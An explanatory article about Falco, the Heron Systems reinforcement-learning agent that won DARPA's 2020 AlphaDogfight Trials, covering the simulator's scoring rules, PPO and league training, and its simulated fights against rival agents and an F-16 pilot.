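# Falco, the Heron Systems Agent That Won DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials

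## The contest and its simulated gun fights

Falco is a neural network that flies a simulated F-16 fighter jet. Heron Systems, a US defence company of about 30 people, trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, and entered it in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran this contest between AI pilots in 2019 and 2020. Falco won the contest, and on 20 August 2020 it beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated gun duels. DARPA gave only the pilot's call sign, Banger. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, described him as a recent graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft.

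Most of what outsiders know about Falco comes from interviews with Ben Bell, its lead developer at Heron, and Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president. Darcey told Overt Defense in an *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the name comes from a wingman in the Star Fox video games. The contest is better documented. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, by DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), is an account from inside the laboratory that hosted it. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), who built Lockheed Martin's second-place agent, describe the simulator's rules in detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*.

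### Why DARPA chose dogfighting

A dogfight is air combat at such close range that the pilots can see each other. New fighter pilots learn to dogfight as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, and the exercise develops their skill and builds trust in them. DARPA wanted to put software through the same test, although it wrote in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) that dogfights "should be rare in the future". Dogfights also suit machine learning because they have a clear objective, a measurable outcome and limits set by the physics of the aircraft. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge, called dogfighting "a closed-world problem" in an interview for Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*.

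The larger plan was a programme called Air Combat Evolution, or ACE. It was designed for a future in which a pilot directs a group of uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit while software does the split-second flying. Pilots will hand over the flying only if they trust the software, so ACE aimed to measure and build both that trust and the software's skill. It would start in simulation, move to small drones and finish with full-size aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the programme's algorithms flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in real air combat exercises in 2023 and 2024.

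The AlphaDogfight Trials came before all this, as a cheap way to find out whether an AI could learn to dogfight at all. DARPA also hoped to attract developers who did not normally work for the military. It invited proposals through a research consortium that anyone could join for $500 a year (*Air Combat Evolution (ACE) AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2019), and it kept the contest formally separate from ACE. There was no prize money. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed both efforts, called the match against a human pilot the "grand prize". Shortly before the final, he said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020) that the contest was about trust in AI, whichever side won that match.

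### Eight teams and three trials

DARPA named the eight teams in October 2019 (DARPA, 2019): Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Lockheed Martin is one of the world's largest arms makers, while DARPA noted in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that the smallest entrant had four people. The teams' methods ranged from hand-written rules to systems that learned everything from experience.

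The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland built the simulator, hosted the events and wrote opponents for the teams to practise on. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile. "Bud FSM" identified the stage of a fight and picked a scripted response. The strongest, "AlphaMav0", had learned by fighting copies of itself.

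The first trial took place on 19–21 November 2019, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020). (DARPA's release after the final gives October, which looks like a mistake, since APL's account also gives November.) The teams flew a simulated F-15 against APL's agents in an unranked exhibition. Many of the AI agents could barely control the aircraft. For the second trial, on 28–30 January 2020, DARPA switched to the F-16, which was used in all later fights, and APL supplied tougher opponents. Javorsek told Aviation Week that by then pilots thought the agents' flying looked a lot like basic fighter maneuvers, the standard turns and positioning used to get behind an opponent.

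DARPA had planned to hold the third trial in Las Vegas in the spring of 2020, in front of an audience of fighter pilots. The pandemic pushed it back to 18–20 August and onto the internet, and the teams used the extra months for practice rounds in May and July. The final then ran over three days:

- On the first day each team fought five of APL's agents.
- On the second day every team fought every other, with 20 fights to a match. These results made up 80% of the score that decided who went through, and the first day's made up the rest, as Overt Defense reported in *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale*.
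- On the third day the top four teams met in a knockout tournament, again with 20 fights to a match. Every fight started from a neutral position, meaning that neither aircraft began with an advantage. The winner then fought Banger five times, also from neutral positions, at varying altitudes.

### The simulator

The F-16 came from JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics model, which is a program that calculates how an aircraft moves from the forces acting on it. JSBSim tracks movement along three axes and rotation about all three, and engineers generally regard it as very accurate. The agents' commands went into a model of the F-16's flight control system, and Falco could not turn harder than a real F-16 can. APL's contribution was to put two of these aircraft into the same sky and keep score. A fight advanced in short cycles:

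1. The simulator sends each agent a list of numbers describing both aircraft.
2. Each agent sends back four numbers. The aileron setting rolls the aircraft, the elevator raises or lowers its nose, the rudder swings the nose left or right, and the throttle sets engine power. All four can vary smoothly, as they do under a pilot's hands.
3. JSBSim calculates where both aircraft will be a fiftieth of a second later.
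4. The simulator works out any damage and checks whether the fight is over. If not, the cycle starts again.

A fight could last at most 300 seconds, or 15,000 cycles at 50 per second. An agent did not have to change its commands every cycle. Bell told Aviation Week that Falco steered about 10 times a second, while many competitors seemed to use the full 50.

According to Pope and colleagues, each agent received its own position, speed, acceleration, orientation, angle to the airflow, fuel, thrust, control surface positions and remaining "health", a number that damage reduces. It also received the opponent's position, speed, orientation, rate of rotation and health. The simulator added no sensor noise, so every agent knew exactly where both aircraft were and how they were moving. Each team chose which of these quantities to use as inputs and could calculate new ones from them.

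Banger had to get the same information by sight. He sat at replica controls wearing a virtual-reality headset, which showed the cockpit view and figures such as airspeed, altitude and distance to the opponent. When the other aircraft was out of sight, an icon pointed towards it, and the view flashed red when he took damage.

An aircraft lost when its health reached zero. Gun damage reduced its health, and health fell to zero immediately if the aircraft dropped below the hard deck, a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet that represented the ground. If both aircraft were still flying after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

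### A gun without a trigger

Each aircraft had an invisible cone projecting from its nose, and an opponent inside the cone lost health automatically for as long as it stayed there. Because the agents did not fire a gun, the teams did not have to teach them when to pull the trigger, a task for which the data are "really sparse", Bell told Aviation Week.

The cone did damage at distances from 500 to 3,000 feet. With d as the distance between the aircraft in feet, the rule in the Lockheed Martin paper is:

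damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d from 500 to 3,000, and zero at any other distance

The damage rate is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. A second of good aim at 500 feet therefore does five times as much damage as a second at 2,500 feet, but a second at less than 500 feet does none. The formula does not include the direction of attack, so a hit from the front does as much damage as a hit from behind.

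Aviation Week wrote of a "1-deg." cone, and Bell used the same figure, while Pope and colleagues give an aperture of 2 degrees. Both figures probably describe the same cone. An aperture is the full angle from one edge to the other, so 2 degrees of aperture leaves one degree on either side of the centre line. The Lockheed Martin team's training formula supports this reading, since it gives the bonus for a hit only when the track angle, the angle between an aircraft's nose and its opponent, is below one degree. Bell also spoke of rivals losing damage when their nose was "off by that one degree". By trigonometry, this cone is about 17 feet across at 500 feet and 105 feet across at 3,000, so keeping an opponent inside it demands very steady flying.

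Human pilots prefer to attack from behind because the target cannot point its gun backwards and, if the pursuer holds the right position, cannot escape by turning. Pilots call that position the control zone. Pope and colleagues describe it as roughly a cone extending back from the target's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000 feet. Most basic fighter maneuvers are ways to reach this zone or keep an opponent out of it.

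The merge is the moment when two approaching fighters pass each other. In a conventional dogfight, both pilots then turn hard, each trying to get behind the other. A pilot can also shoot while approaching the merge. A gun attack from the opponent's front is called a high-aspect shot. In the most extreme case, the two aircraft fly straight at each other, and each may be inside the other's cone. Falco won most of its fights against Banger this way, with what DeMay and colleagues call "quick kills at the merge".

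### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. Falco observes the two aircraft and chooses the four control settings. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next action, and Falco's policy is a neural network. One cycle of observing and acting is a time step, which for Falco lasted about a tenth of a second, according to Darcey. During the fight, the agent also receives a reward, a number that the training procedure uses to measure how well the agent is doing.

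Over a great many fights, training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. It aims to maximise the total reward over time, which matters in a dogfight because a hard turn gains nothing at first and helps only if the nose swings onto the target some seconds later. The agent also has to keep trying actions that look worse than the ones it currently chooses most, because otherwise it can't learn whether any of them is better.

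APL's simulator rewarded agents for damage dealt, the obvious reward for this game. On its own, this reward hardly works because it is sparse, the term researchers use for a reward that an agent rarely receives. An untrained policy moves the controls more or less at random. To score a hit, it must have the opponent within 3,000 feet and inside a cone of one degree either side of the nose, which covers only about one part in 13,000 of all the directions in which an aircraft could point. The agent could fly for a very long time without a single hit, and as long as its reward stays at zero, training has no basis for favoring a good turn over a bad one.

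One remedy is reward shaping, in which the designers add smaller rewards for things that usually lead to a hit. Lockheed Martin's team gave part of its agent a penalty equal to the track angle divided by 180. An aircraft pointing 90 degrees away from its opponent scores −0.5 and one pointing 60 degrees away scores about −0.33, so the agent can learn which way to turn before it hits anything. The team also started many training fights with one aircraft already in the other's cone, which made hits common from the start. APL's researchers preferred a curriculum for their own agents, starting with easy versions of the task and making them harder as the agents improved.

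DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often rewards behaviour the designers did not intend, and that it can keep an agent from finding the best policy because the designers have already written part of the solution into the reward. Heron accepted that risk but added little to the reward. Darcey described a "very simple reward scheme" based on track angle and distance to the target.

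## How Heron trained the agent, and for how long

Heron used a single neural network for all the flying and fighting. Darcey told Janes, a defence news publisher, that the company used reinforcement learning for everything from controlling the aircraft to making tactical decisions. He said some rivals wrote expert systems, which follow rules taken from human specialists, and others arranged several components in a hierarchy. Bell also credited this choice for Heron's success. "We didn't try to combine any kind of expert systems," he said in a Q&A after the match, quoted by Tech Monitor.

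Engineers call this end-to-end learning. Falco had no separate program to decide when to turn or attack. Darcey told Overt Defense that Heron worked first on aircraft handling and then on recognising opportunities. He compared the agent to a basketball player who knows how to reach the basket but still needs the body control to get there. Progress was slow at first, and Bell admitted that Heron's agents still flew badly a week before the first trial.

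Nobody wrote Falco's tactics, but people still influenced its training. According to Janes, Heron replayed its agent's flights and reviewed them with a subcontractor, BGI, to find weaknesses. Heron presumably then changed the training to address them. Darcey also mentioned two virtual-reality cockpits that Heron used for "helping training these agents", without explaining how.

Heron's method was also model-free. A model-based agent can predict the results of several moves and compare them before making one. JSBSim calculated how the aircraft moved, but Falco couldn't run it ahead to see where a turn would lead. Bell told Aviation Week that doing without a model let Heron start training on the first day, and that a bad model would have made the agent worse. Behr, in *AI Pilot Defeats Human in DARPA Fighter Combat Simulation*, quotes a company statement that the agent "performs advanced tactical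 planning on long time horizons". Without a model, that planning was probably more like a habit learned over many fights than a calculation made during one.

### Lockheed Martin's hierarchy

Lockheed Martin's second-place agent, PHANG-MAN, was model-free too, but its structure was very different. Pope and colleagues trained three policies separately:

- The control zone policy tries to get behind the opponent, into the position from which the opponent cannot escape.
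- The aggressive shooter prefers close-range shots, which do the most damage, even when they leave it open to a counterattack.
- The conservative shooter values a shot equally at any distance and tries to keep the opponent in its sights.

A fourth policy, the selector, chose ten times a second which of the three would fly the next five control steps. The team froze the three policies before training the selector, so that their behaviour would not change while it learned.

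The team wrote a detailed reward by hand for each policy. The control zone policy's reward was the sum of six terms, covering position relative to the opponent, closing speed, aiming at the opponent, being aimed at, flying too low and getting too close. The penalty for low flying was almost zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200, so the policy scored better if it pulled up well before the 1,000-foot hard deck. The rewards for the two shooter policies did not depend on which way the opponent was facing, so these policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Fighter pilots advised on the control zone reward. Experts, including a former pilot, watched replays of all three policies, and the team adjusted the rewards in response.

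This design let the engineers fix a weakness by adding a policy for it. In the team's tests, the selector won at least as often as the best single policy against every opponent. But it could only combine behaviours the team had already thought of. Falco beat PHANG-MAN in the final, but the result doesn't show which design is better, because the teams also differed in learning algorithm, control rate, training opponents and probably the amount of training.

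### The switch to PPO

Heron began with soft actor-critic, the algorithm Lockheed Martin used throughout. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the "actor", together with a "critic" that estimates how much reward to expect from a situation. Soft actor-critic also rewards the policy for varying its choices, and it stores past experience so it can learn from the same steps repeatedly. Lockheed Martin's store held five million steps.

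Darcey told Overt Defense that Heron's agents stopped improving, and that many experiments pointed to the algorithm as the cause. Heron switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO) and "pretty much relaunched the training". He said this was after one of the trials, "probably back in February or March", which would mean after the second trial in January 2020. But he also said that Heron was far ahead in April and then plateaued during the pandemic delay while its rivals caught up. Either Heron hit two plateaus or it switched later than he remembered.

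It isn't clear why soft actor-critic held Heron back. The stored fights it learned from may have become misleading as the opponents improved, but Lockheed Martin's agent, also trained with soft actor-critic, faced changing opponents too and still came second.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simple way to keep each change to a policy small. Training repeats four steps:

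1. Several copies of the simulator run the current policy and record what happens.
2. For each recorded action, the algorithm estimates the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the critic expected.
3. It goes over this batch several times, adjusting the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. It discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

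The danger lies in step 3, where repeated passes over the same data can change the policy too much. PPO guards against this with the quantity it tries to maximise, called the clipped objective:

L(θ) = average over the batch of min( r(θ) × A, clip(r(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

- θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network.
- A is the advantage of a recorded action.
- r(θ) is the probability that the new policy gives to that action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. It equals 1 before any change.
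- ε is a small constant that sets how far r(θ) can usefully move. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit.
- min takes the smaller of the two products.

Suppose the old policy had a 20% chance of turning hard left in some situation, and the turn worked well, with an advantage of 2. With ε at 0.2, the objective for this one action changes as follows. (Falco's controls varied smoothly, so the real calculation would use probability densities, but it works in the same way.)

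| New probability of the turn | r | r × A | Clipped r × A | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 22% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 24% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Raising the turn's probability from 20% to 24% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing, so this action provides no incentive to go past 24% until the algorithm has collected new fights. If the turn had worked badly, with an advantage of −2, cutting its probability below 16% would add nothing. If an update mistakenly raised that bad turn's probability to 30%, the objective would be the full −3.0 instead of the clipped −2.4, so lowering the probability would still improve the objective.

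Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2. Without clipping it averaged −0.39, largely because it scored far below the random policy on one task.

PPO needs a lot of experience because it discards each batch after training on it. Collecting that much was practical in this contest because the simulator ran much faster than real time, according to DeMay and colleagues.

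### A league of 102 opponents

Falco trained against 102 other agents, a group Heron called a league. Bell told Aviation Week that these agents had different rewards, neural network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft.

Variety matters because an agent that trains only against itself can cycle through strategies without improving overall. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains this with rock-paper-scissors. If an agent prefers rock, its successor learns paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock, even though each beats the one before. In a dogfight, an agent that has met only opponents who turn level after the merge might beat them every time, then lose to the first one that climbs. Against 102 different opponents, a trick that beats only one kind earns little reward. According to The Decoder's summary of Heron's explanation, the league kept the agent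 from specialising in one type of opponent.

Bell said the league made Falco robust enough to beat any opponent, including the human. Falco's wins over rival teams' agents and over Banger fit that explanation. But Heron released no comparison with a smaller or less varied league, so nobody outside the company can say how much the league's size and variety helped. Lockheed Martin also used varied opponents, training its agent against 30 others as well as copies of itself.

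Darcey called the league "pretty similar" to the one used for AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy video game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a system with several specific features:

- "Main agents" try to beat everyone, and more often face the opponents that beat them.
- "Main exploiters" play only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
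- "League exploiters" look for weaknesses shared by the whole league.
- The league keeps copies of agents from earlier in training as opponents, and it created almost 900 players in all.
- Every agent starts by imitating human games and receives a penalty for straying too far from human play.

Heron never publicly confirmed using any of these. Bell said that Heron used only reinforcement learning, which suggests that Falco did not start by imitating people. AlphaStar's types of agent differed mainly in how the system chose their opponents, while Heron's agents differed in their rewards, networks and controls. Darcey may have meant only that in both systems a population of agents improved by fighting one another. He did say that Heron "picked the winners" from its league.

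### What the reward contained

Darcey said Heron's reward included the track angle, the distance to the target and "some other things built off of that", which he did not list. Bell said in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that the agent put equal emphasis on damaging its opponent and on limiting its own risk. Something in the reward must therefore have reflected the danger to Falco, because an aircraft's own track angle shows only where its nose is pointing, and the distance is the same for both sides. A penalty based on the opponent's track angle would do this and would fit Darcey's phrase, though that is an inference.

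Heron also had to stop its agents from flying too low. Bell told Aviation Week that in earlier trials they had dropped below the hard deck in almost half of defensive situations, and that eliminating this became the focus for the third trial. He did not say whether Heron added a penalty for it. The agents in the league had different rewards, so Darcey's short description may not exactly match the reward used to train Falco.

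### Four billion time steps

The best-known figure for Falco's training, four billion, came from Heron, but journalists reported it in different units. Behr wrote of "over 4 billion simulations". Aviation Week gave "at least 4 billion training examples" in one place and "billions of dogfights" in another. *AI Versus Ace*, an item in a machine learning newsletter, reported that the model had flown "4 billion dogfights" and called this equivalent to roughly 12 years of combat experience.

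The figures of four billion fights and 12 years can't both be right, because each fight would then have lasted less than a tenth of a second.

Darcey cleared up the confusion in the Overt Defense interview. The interviewer recalled hearing "five weeks and four billion steps" in Heron's question-and-answer session and asked whether the steps were separate scenarios. Darcey answered that they were units of time, and added, "I think they are hundred millisecond blocks". He sounded slightly unsure, but Bell had independently said that Falco controlled the aircraft at "around 10 hertz", or 10 times a second, as Aviation Today (2020) quoted him. The arithmetic also supports Darcey:

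- Four billion steps of 0.1 seconds make 400 million seconds, which is about 111,000 hours or 12.7 years of flight.
- Four billion fights of only ten seconds each would make 40 billion seconds, or more than 1,200 years.

Training probably included millions of fights. Four billion steps would make 40 million fights of ten seconds each, or about 1.3 million if each ran to the 300-second limit.

Heron's computers had to process about 1,300 steps a second, about 130 times real time, to get through four billion steps in five weeks. The resulting 111,000 simulated hours are more than 50 times Banger's 2,000-plus hours in the F-16. However, a pilot's total includes take-offs, landings and routine flying, while Falco spent all its hours training for this one game.

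Darcey gave a larger figure in the same interview, saying that the agent Heron submitted had "31 years of flight training time". Aviation Week similarly wrote of 30 years' experience. At ten steps a second, 31 years would take nearly 10 billion steps. Four billion steps would fill 31 years only if each lasted about a quarter of a second, which contradicts what both men said about the control rate. Counting the flight time of both aircraft in every fight would raise the total from 12.7 years to about 25, still too low. Neither man explained the difference, but perhaps the four billion steps covered only part of the training, since Aviation Week's wording was "at least".

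Heron trained the agent on its own servers. The Overt Defense interviewer recalled Heron saying it used Nvidia "GTX 6000s" as graphics processors, probably a slip for the Quadro RTX 6000, a professional card of the time. Darcey said the price "isn't cheap, but not crazy", but he did not say how many machines Heron had. Lockheed Martin's team rented an Amazon server with 64 ordinary processors and eight graphics processors, which could run 21 simulations at once. JSBSim's flight calculations are demanding, so the ordinary processors limited the server's speed. Each of Lockheed's three flying policies took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the selector took up to a week.

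### What Heron did not disclose

Heron left out most of what another team would need to reproduce Falco. It did not describe the network's size or layout, or say which of the simulator's measurements the network received. It also did not publish the reward formula, its PPO settings, or the league's rules for matching, keeping and dropping agents.

After the contest, Heron said it would publish some details of the training later in 2020, according to Behr. No such paper appears to be public, although a talk or a less prominent report may exist. In July 2021, Shield AI, another American company developing AI pilots, announced that it had bought Heron, Selinger reported in *Artificial intelligence firms Shield AI, Heron Systems join forces*.

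Heron released a reinforcement learning framework called adeptRL, but there is no confirmation that it used adeptRL for Falco. The project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists two learning algorithms, A2C and IMPALA, but not PPO or soft actor-critic, and it doesn't mention F-16s. However, Bell had used adeptRL to win a 2018 competition for agents playing the video game Doom. The framework also lets users add their own algorithms and simulators, so Heron could have kept a private version for the AlphaDogfight Trials.

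## Why the agent attacked head-on, and how it won

Observers often called Falco aggressive because at the start of a fight it turned straight towards its opponent, flew at it with the gun cone on the target, and broke away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision.

Human pilots work towards a shot from behind, as fighter pilots told GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech team in the contest, when it interviewed them for its own agent. A US Navy squadron commander wrote in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that good pilots think two or three merges ahead and gain a few degrees at each one until they can settle into a comfortable shot from behind.

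The commander thought a head-on gunshot was unlikely to hit, and training rules forbid it anyway. Two jets meeting head-on are in gun range for about three seconds. In that time the pilot has to line up with the target's path, judge the distance, work out how far ahead to aim, fire and avoid a crash. A kill at very close range is also dangerous for the winner, who may fly into the wreckage.

Most of these problems did not exist in the simulator. The gun worked like "a laser beam" (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*), so an agent could point directly at its target instead of ahead of it. There was no wreckage to hit, and agents apparently faced no penalty for nearly colliding.

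### Where the tactic came from

"We never told it to shoot on the merge like that," Darcey told Overt Defense, explaining that the tactic emerged among the agents in Heron's league. As they improved at basic fighter maneuvers, the agents struggled to hold a steady shot on one another, and many fights ended in draws. Some agents then found that they could open with a head-on shot and try to set up another if the opponent avoided the first. Those agents won more often, and Heron selected the winners.

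He presented this as what Heron thinks happened. Heron has not published draw rates or win rates from the league, so outsiders can't check the sequence. There is some evidence that the contest's rules would produce such a tactic, because Lockheed Martin's two shooter policies also learned to attack head-on. The reward Darcey described, like the rewards for those policies, gave an agent no obvious reason to prefer getting behind its opponent.

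Lockheed's result also suggests that the tactic can appear without a league full of draws, because the shooters' training fights mostly began with one aircraft already in the other's gun cone. The draws may better explain why the tactic came to dominate Heron's league than why an agent first tried it.

A head-on attack exposes the attacker too. Bell told Sandboxx News that if the agent sees a 51% chance of a kill as it enters a neutral merge, "it's going to take it". This makes sense if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and the attack always ends in a win or a loss. A 51% chance of winning is then worth 0.51 − 0.49 = +0.02, slightly better than a draw. If a loss counted ten times as much as a win, the agent would need about a 91% chance of winning to justify the attack.

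A pilot risking their life has good reason to demand odds closer to the second figure. Bell said Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety, but added that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective.

The published scoring rule can explain the head-on attacks without any hidden fault in the simulation. A frontal hit counted in full, and an agent could take the shot without first winning a long turning fight. A fault is still possible, and The Next Web reported that Javorsek wondered whether the agent had been "latching onto some weird digital artifact."

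### A head-on pass in numbers

If two F-16s fly straight at each other at 600 feet a second each, or about 410 miles an hour, the distance between them shrinks from 3,000 feet to 500 in 2.1 seconds. As they close, the damage rate rises steadily from 0 to 1 unit a second. An aircraft that keeps perfect aim therefore deals an average of half a unit a second, or 1.04 units in all.

The table follows the pass step by step. Its numbers come from applying the contest's damage formula to this imagined pass, not from measurements of a real fight.

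| Distance apart (feet) | Time since 3,000 feet (seconds) | Damage per second | Total damage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,400 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1,800 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 1,200 | 1.50 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 800 | 1.83 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Nearly half the damage comes in the last 0.6 seconds. An aircraft that loses its aim for only the final quarter of a second, inside 800 feet, deals 0.81 units of damage instead of 1.04. Losing aim for the first quarter of a second reduces the damage by less than 0.02 units.

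If each aircraft starts with one unit of health, the one with perfect aim destroys its opponent when they are about 550 feet apart. An opponent that lost its aim at 800 feet has done 0.81 units of damage by then, so the winner has 0.19 left. Even when two aircraft fly almost identical attacks, one can therefore destroy the other and survive.

The starting health of one unit is an assumption, because Pope and colleagues don't give the real value. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes a separate dogfight simulator that starts each aircraft at one, but its rules are different. Some training fights in the Lockheed Martin paper ended a single step after the first hit, which suggests a much lower value, because a step lasts a fiftieth of a second and can do at most 0.02 units of damage. But Falco usually needed several hits to beat Banger, and it often finished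 its wins over Lockheed with little health left. A value near one fits those fights better than a value so low that any brief hit would kill.

A faster pass does less damage. With perfect aim, the total damage is 1,250 divided by the closing speed in feet per second. Pressman reported that the aircraft in the match with Banger exceeded 500 miles an hour. If both flew at 500, they would close at about 1,470 feet per second, and a perfect attack would do 0.85 units of damage. If it takes one unit to destroy an aircraft, the target would survive to a second merge.

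### Holding the aim steady

Justin Mock, an Air Force pilot who commentated on the contest, credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Bell credited Falco's smooth control, which was helped by issuing about 10 commands a second instead of the 50 he thought most rivals used.

Bell argued in remarks quoted by Aviation Today that the lower rate of corrections helped the agent "to be certain". It could improve the aim because an agent that can correct its course only occasionally has to line up so that its path over the next three seconds will keep the opponent inside the cone. Falco had no model to calculate that path, so it presumably learned which approaches tended to stay on target and which drifted off.

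In the imagined pass above, Falco would send about 21 sets of commands as the aircraft closed from 3,000 to 500 feet apart, and an agent sending 50 sets a second would send about 104. The aircraft would come 120 feet closer between Falco's commands, so a bad command would do more harm, but Falco would have fewer chances to jerk the nose from side to side.

The lower rate may also have made training easier, though Bell did not mention this. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, so that each counts for slightly less with every step of delay. Lockheed's discount was 1% a step. At 50 steps a second, a hit three seconds away is 150 steps away and counts for 22% of its value. At 10 steps a second, it is 30 steps away and counts for 74%. Heron did not publish its discount, but an agent that acts less often can generally connect an early turn with a later hit across fewer decisions.

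Lockheed's experience is a reason for caution about Bell's explanation. Its first control zone policy also ran at 10 commands a second, and the team later moved to 50. But the newer version also had an extra penalty for getting too close, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the control rate, and neither team published a test that does.

### Beating the other agents

Falco entered the knockout rounds as the top-ranked agent. It beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17-2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16-4 in the final, according to DeMay and colleagues. Lockheed had beaten PhysicsAI 13-2 in the other semi-final. Each semi-final had 20 fights, and the remaining ones were presumably draws. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Falco against other computer-controlled aircraft.

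The final was closer than the 16-4 score suggests. In most fights Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, but Falco often came out of it with little health left. Pope and colleagues found that PHANG-MAN scored 7% more hits than Falco, but from farther away, so its hits did less damage on average.

The Lockheed team also noticed that its agent seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet and move into position for the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking. In the worked example, that range corresponds to the last quarter-second, when the damage rate is highest. Describing the same fights from Heron's side, Bell told Aviation Week that both aircraft were pointing at each other and doing damage, and that Falco won many of the fights in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's aim slipped out of the cone. By Lockheed's account, PHANG-MAN may have been turning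 away by then, so its losses aren't clear evidence that it aimed badly.

Pope and colleagues suspect that their training caused this. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health, to provide more practice at shooting and being shot at. This made the fights longer, and in a long fight a good position for the next exchange is worth more than a little extra damage now. They also hadn't told the agent how much health its opponent had left, so it could give up an attack that was about to succeed.

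Their reward formulas suggest another cause. The bonus for a hit fell to half strength at 1,000 feet and to about 2% at 800, while the penalty for being hit was still near full strength at 500. At close range, PHANG-MAN was therefore trained with almost no reward for attacking and a large penalty for being a target, even though the contest's rule gave the most damage at those distances. This is an inference from the formulas, and the team did not test it.

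When PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange, it could generally gain a better position and keep it, so Falco's advantage in the final lay mainly in its opening attack. Darcey told Overt Defense that he didn't know whether Heron would have won in June or July, after its rivals had caught up.

### Five fights with Banger

Banger had watched Falco's earlier fights, and he began his match with standard fighter tactics. Falco won the first four rounds quickly, wearing down his aircraft's health over a series of looping merges. Pressman wrote that Falco won all five rounds "in under two minutes", which probably means each round, because Aviation Week put the whole match at 10 minutes.

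Banger lasted longer in each successive fight, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, but he never hit Falco. The Navy commander counted 15 valid uses of the gun by Falco across the five fights and none by Banger. That averages three per win, so some of the "quick kills at the merge" took more than one pass.

When Banger tried to dodge the head-on attack, Falco could twist round behind him more easily than a human pilot could, according to Pressman. Before the last fight, Banger said on the broadcast that the standard moves were not working and that he was losing much of his health in the first turn. He planned to get inside Falco's turn or stay clear of its nose.

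In the fifth fight, the human pilot turned hard away from Falco, reaching nine times the force of gravity (9 G). He also manoeuvred out of plane, climbing or diving away from the level in which Falco was turning. These moves got him through the early merges for the first time. The Next Web reported that for a few seconds Falco could not bring its nose low enough to hit him. The two aircraft then settled into a two-circle fight, in which each flies its own circle and the one that swings its nose round faster gains the advantage.

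Banger was also taking the fight down towards the hard deck, where an opponent diving after him might go too low and lose. One of the four finalists crashed three times that day, and Heron's own agents had often made the same mistake in earlier trials. Bell thought Banger was trying to exploit that weakness, and told Aviation Week that "thankfully we didn't hard-deck."

Reports differ on how low they went. The Next Web mentions a drop to 13,000 feet, far above the 1,000-foot limit, while The War Zone describes a long turning fight "on the deck". The higher figure may come from an earlier moment in the descent. Falco stayed above the limit and won again. One fight isn't enough to show that Heron had removed the weakness, but this was the first time in the match that Banger had seriously tested it.

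The fifth fight also gave Falco a chance to win without its usual head-on attack. The Next Web described it getting back onto Banger's tail within seconds. Darcey said that when Banger or Lockheed's agent declined the head-on pass and a two-circle fight followed, Falco could use basic fighter manoeuvres to get behind its opponent and shoot. This fits his account of the league, where agents had become good at those manoeuvres before the head-on shot became dominant. PHANG-MAN usually had the advantage once it got past the first exchange, so Falco was not necessarily the best agent at them.

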